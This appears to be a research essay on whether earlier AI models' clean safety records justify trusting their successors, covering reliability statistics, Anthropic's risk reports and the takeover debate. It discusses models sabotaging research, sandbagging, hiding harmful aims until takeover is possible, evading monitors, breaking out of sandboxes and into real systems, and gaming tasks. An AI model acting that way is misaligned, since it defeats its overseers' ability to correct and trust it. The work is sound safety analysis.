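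With these numbers, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The paper omits its proof, and Salako and colleagues' formula gives about 160 for the same inputs, so six to eight winter scenarios are probably worth one summer scenario. Each further winter scenario adds less than the one before.

This case is favourable because the car is unchanged, the new conditions are probably easier, and weather records provide some evidence for φ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. The closest parallel in AI is giving the same model to new customers whose requests are probably less dangerous.

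### Whether AI models fit the assumptions

Some researchers have begun to apply related methods to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a range of prior beliefs and calculates a range for the chance that a model will run for a given time without failing. Using one model's record to judge the next also requires assumptions about how the two models are related, and those assumptions are harder to defend for language models than for cars.

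#### Similar products

Littlewood and Wright call two products similar if an assessor who has seen neither in use has no reason to expect one to be more reliable, even though they may turn out to differ. Few people would call GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra similar in this sense, because Astra is more capable and harder to monitor. Littlewood and Wright's model also assumes no trend from one product to the next. A developer whose methods are steadily improving deserves better odds than (k − 1)/k, and one whose models gain dangerous abilities faster than it can build safeguards deserves worse.

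It is also unclear what counts as a product. Nine small updates to one model are mostly the same product, so they would not justify a 9/10 chance for a model trained from scratch. Counting only newly trained models seems fairer, but most developers have released so few that (k − 1)/k stays well below the confidence anyone would want about catastrophic harm.

#### Independent and visible failures

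All these formulas treat each use as an independent trial. With language models, one discovery can cause many failures at once. If someone finds a wording that defeats a model's safeguards and posts it online, it may work in thousands of conversations that week. The months without such failures before the discovery are therefore much weaker evidence than the number of conversations suggests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) show how to include doubts about independence in the conservative calculation. Even small departures from independence can change the results significantly, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

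The formulas also assume that somebody notices every failure, which is reasonable for fatal car accidents but not for everything an AI model might do. Suppose the same numbers described tasks instead of miles, and people noticed only one in ten of the old model's severe failures. Its 75.5 million clean tasks would then count as only about 7.5 million. With φ at 0.95, the new model would need about 78 million clean tasks of its own instead of 51 million, even if people noticed all of its failures. The 78 million is slightly more than the 75.5 million it would need if the assessor ignored the old model.

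These formulas do not apply if the old model had a severe failure. Salako and colleagues considered only records without failures and left records with failures for later work.

#### An honest φ

Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. There is little such evidence for AI models. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, three of the five Claude models that had a predecessor in the same product line took severely harmful actions no more often than that predecessor. In its test of attempts to leave the sandbox, all five did at least as well as their predecessors. These releases therefore suggest a φ of about 0.6 for severely harmful actions and a higher one for attempts to leave the sandbox. Neither test measures how often severe failures occur in real use.

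Even five successes out of five are weak evidence, as they were for GPT-4o's updates. An assessor relying on counting alone would need 59 successes in a row to support a φ of 0.95.

A developer can also justify a value of φ without counting. If it has added an independent block to an otherwise unchanged model, it can give good reasons for a φ close to 1, at least for the failures that the block prevents. For a newly trained and more capable model, a φ above 0.9 for severe failures seems hard to defend at present. If θ is 0.9 and φ is no higher, the predecessor's record adds nothing in this calculation. With a lower θ, the record can help, but only a little. For example, with the car's numbers, a θ of 0.6 and a φ of 0.8, the new version would need about 256 million clean miles on its own. An equally long clean record for the old version would reduce this to about 237 million.

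Developers have an incentive to choose a generous φ. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to pick whichever belief gives the most favourable result. Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe how a nuclear operator and its regulator could negotiate instead. They agree on the claim, then each states how much they doubt the beliefs that support it, and they argue about those numbers. A regulator can challenge a φ of 0.95 by asking how many earlier replacements turned out worse, but a general assurance that the company has a good track record is harder to challenge.

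### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Littlewood and Wright would accept the criticism that their model is not cautious enough, but they would be suspicious of any change to its assumptions that produced much more confidence. For safety-critical systems, they think it safest to assume that evidence is worth little unless there are sound scientific reasons to think otherwise.

Salako and Muhammad compared the conservative method with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. The ordinary calculation requires 4,602 demands without a failure to give about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. The conservative method, which uses only part of the same starting belief, requires between about 39,000 and 47,000. In some cases, no number of later successes can restore any confidence after a single failure.

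Salako and Muhammad answer that people who find this excessive are misreading it. The method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and the observations allow. If it gives zero confidence, the assessor has given no reason to rule out a very unreliable system. This is a good defence when the worst case could really happen, such as a new model that is slightly too dangerous and passes its tests by luck.

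This defence is weaker when the worst case is something nobody believes, such as a new car that is bad only if the old one is superb. In another 2018 example, Zhao and colleagues found that ten earlier products with clean records increased the assessor's doubt about the development process from 5% to 5.7%. They concluded that the assessor had stated too few beliefs for the method to be useful, so they added more. Unconditional improvement also came from adding a belief in this way. An absurd result is thus a reason to ask what the assessor knows but has not said. But the added belief still needs evidence, and with AI models that evidence may not exist.

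The method's result is also conservative only as a statement of confidence in a limit on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in that limit does not also give the highest expected failure rate, so using it to estimate the expected rate will give a result that is too optimistic. The lowest confidence is also different from a best guess. An assessor with a φ of 0.8 may think the new model is probably safer than the old one without contradicting the calculation, which shows only that this belief can't yet support 95% confidence that severe failures are rare enough.

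Developers might never release a new system if they had to reach that level before anyone used it, since much of the evidence can come only from use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting initial use so that the total risk is acceptable even though confidence in the system is low. Each period of safe operation then adds to the new system's own record and supports somewhat more use in the next period.

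## How Anthropic's risk reports use experience with earlier models

To do the calculations in reliability research, an assessor must state how likely a new system is to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Anthropic has made a similar qualitative judgement since October 2025, when it began publishing reports on whether its models might help cause a catastrophe. Four of these reports contain a continuity argument, that a new model is probably safe because it resembles earlier models that behaved well in use.

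The risk, which Anthropic at first called sabotage, is that a model with powerful tools and access inside an AI company or a government might use them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could falsify safety research results or hide a weakness in important code. Anthropic looks mainly for coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations, possibly while hiding them. It is less confident that it can rule out context-dependent misalignment, in which a model acts on a harmful aim only in a few unusual situations.

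| Report | Model assessed | Earlier models used as evidence | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.5 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Less capable Claude models | Low |

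The ratings do not include probabilities. In the first report, Anthropic (2025) explained that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise estimate. Readers can therefore tell that the August rating is worse than the others, but not how much worse.

### The pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first assessment as practice for reports that the company's own rules might later require. It covered Opus 4, the immediate successor to Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had a very large number of users, and Anthropic's staff had let it work as a coding agent on the company's research systems. Researchers inside and outside the company had also spent at least several person-years looking for signs of harmful aims. Anthropic had seen nothing to suggest that Sonnet 3.7 had made a viable attempt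 at sabotage.

Anthropic drew "partial reassurance" about Opus 4 from this record. Sonnet 3.7 had been poor at subtle scheming even when testers tried to elicit it. Testers would therefore probably have caught Opus 4 scheming, unless it was far more capable than Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 also seemed not to hide coded steps in its written reasoning, and Opus 4 reasoned in a similar way. Sonnet 3.7 had helped run some of the tests on Opus 4, and its good behaviour in real use made it less likely that the model had secretly sabotaged those tests.

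The record also let Anthropic check its pre-release tests. Earlier models had behaved in real use much as they had before release, and the minor problems that users encountered had generally shown up in testing too, such as writing code that passes the particular checks it will face without solving the task. If the same tests find nothing worrying in a new model, this history is a reason to trust the tests' results. This seems a better use of the record than arguing directly from one model's good behaviour to the next model's, because the tests can stay much the same while the model changes. But these problems were minor, so the history is weaker evidence that the tests would catch severe ones.

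The tests missed at least one problem. After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model too readily affirmed the beliefs of simulated users with serious delusions if they kept insisting over a long conversation. A smaller study before release had mostly given good results because Opus 4 tended to challenge delusions early in a conversation. Anthropic judged the problem irrelevant to sabotage.

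Comparison with earlier models also eased the worry that Opus 4 might be pretending to be less able than it was. Its mistakes on long tasks fitted a pattern of gradual improvement from one model to the next. If Opus 4 was faking those mistakes, models must have quickly gone from being unreliable to being both reliable and able to fake unreliability. Anthropic wrote that without similar earlier models it would have been somewhat more concerned, and would have wanted more evidence from the model's internal workings.

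### Which later models the pilot covers

Anthropic listed the claims on which the conclusion of its Opus 4 assessment depended, to decide whether the assessment could also cover a later model. For each claim, it gave an example of something that would put the claim in doubt, such as a new model with much better reasoning. The assessment covers a later model only if nothing of this kind applies to that model.

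Opus 4.1 met this test. Anthropic had run a smaller set of checks on it and found no major new concerns and no greater ability to carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. It reasoned in much the same way as Opus 4 and was only moderately more capable.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the test. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models were more aware of being evaluated. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better in it than in real use, and Anthropic's reassurance depended on models behaving the same way in both. Anthropic concluded that the report would need at least minor revisions to cover either model. Evaluation awareness was the only reason it gave for leaving out Haiku 4.5, so an assessor who compared only the models' capabilities could have missed the problem.

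Anthropic did not assume that Opus 4.1, a small upgrade, would behave like the original, so the model also qualified partly on evidence of its own. However, the company had released all three models before it finalised the report, so it was applying the rule with hindsight, which is easier than using it to decide whether to release a model.

### The argument for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 gives the continuity argument in its clearest form. It has five steps.

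1. People had used earlier models, including Opus 4.5, very widely and sometimes where the stakes were relatively high.
2. If any of those models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs.
3. It had seen none.
4. Its way of developing models therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least when they are broadly similar to the earlier ones.
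5. Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it is very unlikely to have them.

The argument is that experience with the old models is evidence about the developer's methods, which in turn are evidence about the new model. Anthropic made the same argument in the company-wide risk report it published that month.

Anthropic cautioned that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument depends on three conditions.

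- Anthropic has experience of deploying a model with similar training.
- That earlier model is not dramatically less capable than the new one.
- The earlier model has shown no significant early warning signs of coherent misaligned goals, even though Anthropic could see a good deal of its use and researchers actively looked for them.

An outsider would struggle to check the first condition. Anthropic described the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as moderate, but removed some details from the public version to protect its intellectual property. It also said it had scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding, "by a large factor". The main evidence that this had done little harm came from Opus 4.6 itself. The model exploited flaws in its tasks not much more often than earlier models, though it was somewhat more over-eager when operating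 a computer through its graphical interface.

The third condition concerns the probability of detection. Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were examining its released models in ways that might reveal serious misalignment. As rough indicators, it cited more than 900 LessWrong forum posts mentioning Claude in a year and more than 1,000 citations of its best-known alignment paper, but acknowledged that both figures overstate the relevant work. Anthropic also knew less about how other organisations used its models than about its own use. It thought most of the risk outside AI developers came from governments, but it had limited knowledge of how they used Claude.

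The record was also less complete than Anthropic believed, because the company did not yet know about the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in weakens the claim that Anthropic would have noticed warning signs. It doesn't refute the argument, because it did not happen during public use and was not evidence of a coherent harmful goal.

Even a perfect record for Opus 4.5 would not show how the changes in training affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives no figures for this, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.5 had harmful goals, and a 90% chance that its use would have exposed any it had. Its clean record then reduces the 10% to about 1%. If Opus 4.6 would inherit any such goals, and there is a 5% chance that the changes in training created new ones, Opus 4.6 has about a 6% chance of having harmful goals, mostly because of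 the changes. Even if the use of Opus 4.5 had been certain to expose harmful goals, the chance for Opus 4.6 would still be 5%.

Anthropic named two further gaps. Someone could poison the training data, changing a model's goals even if its capabilities and training methods stayed the same. A model could also have harmful goals and wait to act on them, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely without earlier failures that gave some warning.

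### When Anthropic would reopen the case

The February report lists circumstances that would put its conclusions in doubt without further investigation. Several have numerical thresholds.

| What changes | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A new model is trained on at least 5 times as many episodes, or attempts at a task |
| Pretraining, the earlier and broader stage of training | Gains equivalent to those from at least 5 times the compute, or computing work |
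| Reasoning | An improvement worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, compared with Opus 4.6 |
| Ability to sabotage | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on any of the sabotage tests |
| Human visibility | Fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what a new model does in a setting where sabotage is a concern |

The two fivefold thresholds were already in the pilot report. They compare a new model with the most recent earlier model that the report covers and that has had more than trivial use, so a series of models could drift far from the original without any of them reaching a threshold. If each of three successors had four times as many episodes as the model before it, the last would have 64 times as many as the first. The FDA's comparisons between medical devices have the same weakness. Anthropic partly avoids it by measuring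 reasoning and some sabotage abilities against Opus 4.6, so gradual gains would eventually reopen the case.

A model that stays below every threshold still isn't automatically covered. Anthropic noted that even a little further training can significantly affect a model's alignment, so it expected to run at least some new checks on nearly every new model it deployed widely. The exception was an update that used less than 5% of the computation in the original model's final training, and only if Anthropic had good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour.

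This requirement is probably more useful than the fivefold figures, because a small change in what training rewards can matter more than a large increase in the same kind of training. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came from a new combination of rewards, and a limit on the amount of training might not have caught it. The fivefold thresholds are still useful because a company sets them before it has a new model it wants to release. But outsiders can't enforce them unless the company discloses how much training each model received.

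### Less weight for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applied the argument to Mythos Preview. The gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the record less weight than before. It still thought a valid argument could be made by focusing on the parts of development that matter most for alignment. The public version omits some of the supporting detail.

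Anthropic also changed its explanation of why its earlier models' record counts as evidence. In February it had stressed how widely people had used those models. In April it argued that the models lacked the ability to hide harmful goals reliably across so much use. This is a better argument, because heavy use reveals little about a model that can conceal what it is doing. But it also means that a record becomes less informative as models get better at concealment. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was more reliable than earlier models at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, so its record will be weaker evidence about its successors than an equally clean record for Opus 4.6 would have been.

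Another piece of evidence for the argument had weakened. Anthropic had deliberately tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It had done this work on much less capable models, so it was now less confident that the result applied.

Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview probably would not attempt sabotage, and it was less confident than it had been about earlier models. It called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but thought the model posed more risk than any before it because its greater capability could make each lapse more harmful and people were giving it more work to do on its own. A successor could therefore behave slightly better than its predecessor in every comparison and still be more dangerous.

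Anthropic dropped the numerical thresholds in this report and wrote only that it would probably redo its analysis for new training runs that might change its assessment. This leaves room for judgement about changes that nobody anticipated, but makes it harder to show that the company should have redone the analysis and did not. Keeping the thresholds as a minimum would have left room for judgement while making such a failure easier to show.

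### The change of rating in August

The August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026. It focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2's record will therefore come only from use inside the company. The argument for Opus 4.6 relied partly on outside users and researchers having had a chance to find problems in its predecessor, and anyone who later cites Model 2's record will not be able to make that argument.

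In its August report, Anthropic uses earlier models as evidence against severe misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations. It reasons that its less capable models had similar training, that they could not have hidden such misalignment, and that it has seen none in them. It concludes that Mythos 5 and Model 2 are very unlikely to have it either. The condition about capability is easier to satisfy than it was in April. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found a smaller jump in capability from Mythos 5 to Model 2 than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

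Much of this depends on the claim that current models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that this claim may be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail. A clean record, clean test results and monitors that flag nothing would all become less reassuring if models had these capabilities, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

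In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a description of the alignment risk posed by Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low". In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", after disclosures about models that had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's in-depth analysis of the incidents as still under way.

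Anthropic maintained in August that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", and said it had chosen "low" because of increased uncertainty. The higher rating seems right, but the explanation is odd, because the incidents had made some of the premises of those arguments less certain. If Anthropic was less sure that it would notice dangerous behaviour, or that it understood its models correctly, then its arguments supported a weaker conclusion than before.

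The incidents also showed a limit of the continuity argument, which concerns coherent harmful goals. Anthropic later attributed the break-ins mainly to recklessness and biased reasoning. The track record had always included some recklessness, and in April Anthropic had warned that extreme cases of it in Mythos Preview might lead to serious harm.

Anthropic took incidents with earlier models into account when it assessed the next ones. In its safety documentation for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, it kept the rating at "low" and cited the uncertainty created by the incident disclosures.

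### METR's reviews and other criticism

METR reviewed the pilot with access to the text that Anthropic had removed from the public version. This access helps with the main difficulty for outsiders, because the private version included a rough estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up computing work between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about whether training had discouraged models from revealing harmful thoughts in their written reasoning. Such training would make the absence of harmful thoughts in that reasoning weaker evidence that a model has none.

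In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The new model's own record should count for more than its predecessors' records, as it did in Littlewood and Wright's example. But a few weeks of use mainly reveal problems that are common and easy to see. This evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

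METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger that AI could speed up research faster than society can cope with. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. After Anthropic planned changes, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took them into account. METR recommended the original to readers because that version assessed the report as METR first received it. A good behavioural record would not have settled this question, because the answer depended on what the model was able to do. A rating of "very low" quoted from a risk report is unclear unless the risk is named.

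Mowshowitz accepts that the August models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across a wide range of situations. He also accepts the early steps of the argument from previous models, but fears that Anthropic relies too heavily on a later step. He thinks the case against misalignment that appears only in particular situations is weak, and sums it up as mostly "our experience suggests this". He believes the conclusion anyway, but sees little other support for it. Experience is probably least helpful here, since a model may have gone through millions of ordinary tasks without meeting the situation that triggers the misalignment.

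Mowshowitz also found a problem with Anthropic's claim that its arguments still supported a "very low" rating for overall risk. The company rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as data poisoning, as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He leaned towards "medium" himself. He also shares Anthropic's concern, raised in the report, that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. Experience with earlier models would then stop being a good guide just when people were relying on it.

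Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that, after release, harmful aims could emerge in one copy of a model during its work and spread to others, for example through a shared memory. Redwood expects this risk to grow as companies give models more ways to retain information. If earlier models had no lasting memory, their good behaviour is poor evidence about a successor that has one, even if its training was almost identical. Anthropic did consider this kind of spread in its Mythos Preview report, and argued that people or monitors would probably notice a complex plan passing between hundreds of copies.

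### How much of each conclusion rests on the record

The pilot's introduction gives four reasons for its conclusion: Opus 4's limited capabilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, safeguards, and its similarity to earlier models. Without the evidence from earlier models, direct tests of Opus 4 would still support much of the case. Anthropic would mainly lose its evidence that such tests predict behaviour in real use. The earlier models therefore add moderate support, and the report gives good reasons for relying on them.

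For Opus 4.6, the record mostly provides a starting belief, like θ in the self-driving car calculations. Anthropic made three claims about dangerous goals: its current methods are unlikely to produce them, its tests found none, and Opus 4.6 could not have hidden them from those tests. It considered no single claim sufficient. Experience with earlier models was one of three reasons for the first claim and gave some support to the third. An assessor who rejected the continuity argument entirely could still think the risk was low, but would have less reason to call it very low.

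The record of earlier models provided less support for Mythos Preview, as Anthropic said. The company relied more on its staff's early use of the model, which provided direct evidence of how it behaved in settings where sabotage might be possible. The August report's dependence on experience is harder to judge because it is indirect. Earlier models provide one of four lines of argument against severe and widespread misalignment, but Anthropic's general experience also underlies its confidence that it would notice dangerous behaviour. If the incidents weaken that confidence, they weaken the other lines of argument as well.

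The ratings also cover mitigation, the chance that Anthropic would stop an attempt before it caused a catastrophe. So a rating of "very low" does not mean that earlier models had shown the new one to be harmless.

### Comparable arguments from other developers

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the pilot's authors called it the first safety case from a leading AI company to cover the usual worries about losing control of a model. Other developers have since published risk reports. Redwood Research found that only Anthropic's Mythos Preview report explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment, but it did not compare how the reports used earlier models as evidence.

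OpenAI has published some of the material that a continuity argument would need, such as its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding tasks. To make an argument like Anthropic's, OpenAI would also have to explain how similar the two models' training was, why people would have noticed if Sol had harmful goals, and how large a change would make Sol's record irrelevant. A regulator could ask Google DeepMind the same questions about successive Gemini models, and could request the answers before the next model is ready.

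## When good behaviour may stop: the case for starting the evidence afresh

Anthropic gave its earlier models' record less weight when the gap in capability between one model and the next grew. Some critics would give such a record no weight, at least for the failures that matter most. They reason that certain failures require an ability that no earlier model had. The earlier models could not have failed in that way however badly the developer had trained them, so their good behaviour is no evidence of how a successor with that ability will behave.

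### A record that either explanation would produce

Bertrand Russell gives the classic illustration in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A chicken expects food whenever it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck instead. Suppose the chicken had wondered whether the man kept it as a pet or for meat. He would have fed it every morning in either case, so no number of feedings could favour one explanation over the other. The chicken needed a different kind of evidence, such as what had happened to the older chickens.

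The same reasoning applies to a developer whose methods may be safe or unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the methods are unsafe change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(quiet record | unsafe methods) / P(quiet record | safe methods).

If no earlier model was skilled enough to break into a well-protected bank without human help, the detection probability for that failure was zero throughout. The probability of a record without such break-ins was therefore 1 whether the developer's methods were safe or unsafe, so the record doesn't change the odds that they are unsafe. An assessor who initially put the chance of unsafe methods at 10% would still put it at 10% after twenty models and a billion users.

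Littlewood and Wright calculated that a new product has a 9 in 10 chance of running without failure after nine predecessors have done so, but the calculation assumes that each predecessor could have failed. Nine AI models that lacked the ability to fail in the relevant way would not count as evidence.

An assessor seldom knows exactly what the earlier models could do. If there was a 20% chance that the latest one had the ability, and a 50% chance that somebody would have seen the resulting failure, the detection probability was 10%. A record with no observed failures then lowers a 10% doubt about the methods only to about 9%. This change is so small that the assessor might as well start again.

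### Two ways for good behaviour to stop

A trait that is harmless in a weak model can be dangerous in a stronger one. One OpenAI model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, whereas its predecessors had given up at the same barrier. Its greater persistence can explain the difference without a hidden aim. The earlier models may have been just as willing to ignore their instructions, but they gave up before that willingness had any effect.

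A model could also behave well because it expects people to catch and correct it if it doesn't. In that case, its behaviour would change once it judged that nobody could stop it, even if its aims stayed the same.

An AI that behaves well while people are in control, without pretending, might stop doing so when it gains power and they no longer are. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who has to decide how much power to give each daughter before he abdicates, but can observe them only while he still rules.

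These possibilities call for different checks. Persistence and corner-cutting show up in weaker models, so an assessor can look for them and consider what they would lead to in a more capable successor. A model waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would try to show no signs of it, so another year of ordinary use might add almost no evidence.

### The gap between Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in every kind of thinking, and with alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match what its makers intend.

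Some writers divide the future at the point where an AI becomes able to overpower humanity. Until then, they argue, developers can test an AI, see it fail and try again, but a later failure would kill the people who might have learned from it. Methods developed before that point therefore have to work after it on the first attempt, in conditions that no one has been able to test.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares relying on an AI's past good behaviour to choosing a dictator. To test whether a colleague called Bob would abuse absolute power, someone could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good conduct would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

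Researchers could instead try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is not capable enough to see through the trick. An AI that has been told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. Reading the AI's internal states would help, but researchers would need a theory of how those states change as the AI becomes more capable, and that theory would be untested.

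On this view, even a large body of successful predictions doesn't show that good behaviour will continue. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, yet it would give the wrong results for a cargo sent between the stars at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to approve the launch because of that discrepancy would have been right, even though the decision would have seemed absurd.

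In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier took the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to imply that studying existing AI can teach nothing about superintelligence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejects that reading in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he holds that such study is relevant but insufficient. His position is compatible with giving a developer's track record some credit.

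The argument establishes that conditions Before and After will differ, but not that any particular method will therefore fail. In *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online debate about the book, one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another answered that an AI has an incentive to attempt a takeover if it can succeed, but mostly lacks one if it would fail. That is a good reason to distrust the record of a model with harmful aims. The new opportunity may change very little for a model without such aims, but the assessor can't assume the model has none, because that is what the record was supposed to show.

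### Whether smaller failures would come first

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave the most detailed reply in that debate. He expects a long series of models rather than a single Bob. Each would do longer and more responsible work than the last, starting with an intern's tasks and moving up to a manager's and perhaps a mayor's. For all of them to seem perfectly helpful until the last one seized power, they would have to hide their aims without fail while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He expects failures to grow in size, and thinks that if humanity loses, it will have had "many shots and missed them all".

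Collier similarly thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will get more than one attempt at controlling a dangerous AI. In a comment in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would agree that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but she objects to the claim that this outcome is certain.

She also thinks the book's argument needs a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky denies that it does, and Bensinger explains why with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but a coup still becomes possible on some particular day, and the general's loyalty before then is poor evidence about what he will do afterwards.

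One participant in the debate imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act only when the estimate reaches 23%. Its behaviour looks fine for 22 days. If its developer can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will act on day 18, when its true chance is 18%. The developer gets a warning but runs an 18% risk of disaster. If the developer survives, it still has to find a way to stop the AI from acting at 23%.

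Barak replied that this treats the AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. There will be many copies of each model and several competing companies, so some copies would probably be caught. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. But copies of one model share parameters and would tend to make the same judgement in the same situation, so the real chance could be much lower. Models from different companies are more independent, though a failure at one company is weaker evidence about another's methods.

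Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be early failures but doubt that these will be clear warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. They argue that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any early disaster would come from a much weaker system. People could then blame the user who misused it, or conclude that a smarter AI would have avoided the mistake.

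Barak's prediction seems more plausible for traits such as recklessness, which a model has no reason to conceal and which cause more damage as it becomes more capable. If a model acts only when it expects to win, early failures would have to come from misjudgements, which become rarer as models improve.

### Whether weaker models could have hidden harmful aims

The record of weaker models still has some value if those models were bad at concealment. Unsafe methods would then probably have led to visible misbehaviour, so a quiet record is more likely under safe methods than unsafe ones and, by Bayes' rule, is some evidence that the methods are safe. Anthropic relied on this reasoning for Mythos Preview, while accepting that it becomes weaker as models get better at hiding things.

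A clean track record is evidence only about aims that the earlier, weaker models already had. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's methods are unsafe, and that unsafe methods would give harmful aims to every model they produce. Five earlier models have been in use, and each would have had an independent 50% chance of revealing such aims. If all five had them, the chance that none revealed them is about 3%, so the clean record lowers the chance that the methods are unsafe from 10% to about 0.3%.

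Suppose that in half of the unsafe cases, harmful aims arise only in models more capable than any released so far. The same clean record then cuts the 10% only to about 5.4%, nearly all of which comes from cases where harmful aims have not yet arisen. Releasing more models without incident below that level of capability could never bring the figure under about 5.3%. A good record can therefore nearly rule out the possibility that a developer's models have always had harmful aims, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the next model will be the first to have them.

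A related problem remains even if the aims arise early. A participant in the debate imagined that every model with hidden aims becomes able to wait undetected at one level of capability, while takeover becomes possible only at a higher level. Researchers could study such models below the lower level, where they make mistakes, but their methods would have to keep working up to the higher one. The models they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were easy to catch. If the two levels are close together, the evidence from weaker models may still be recent when it is needed, but if they are several releases apart, a long and reassuring record could consist entirely of models that had learned to wait.

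### Whether lessons from earlier models would still work

Gradualists also expect each model to help people control the next one. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued this in his review of the book, which Bensinger quotes. He sees the task as a chain in which people first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI on the next, and so on. He thinks the book skips this period, which would provide a great deal of AI labour for safety research and a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

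MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, supports having the option to slow development, and calls the present situation crazy. But he objects to confidence that all the work people might do along the chain, with AI help and extra time, would be insufficient, and asks how anyone could know this.

Bensinger doubts the chain would hold. He thinks researchers mostly produce patches that remove a symptom but not its cause, and that an AI too limited to notice its own conflicting aims may also be too limited to solve the problem. One participant in the debate with Barak added that current methods depend on trial and error, which can't work for a model whose first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

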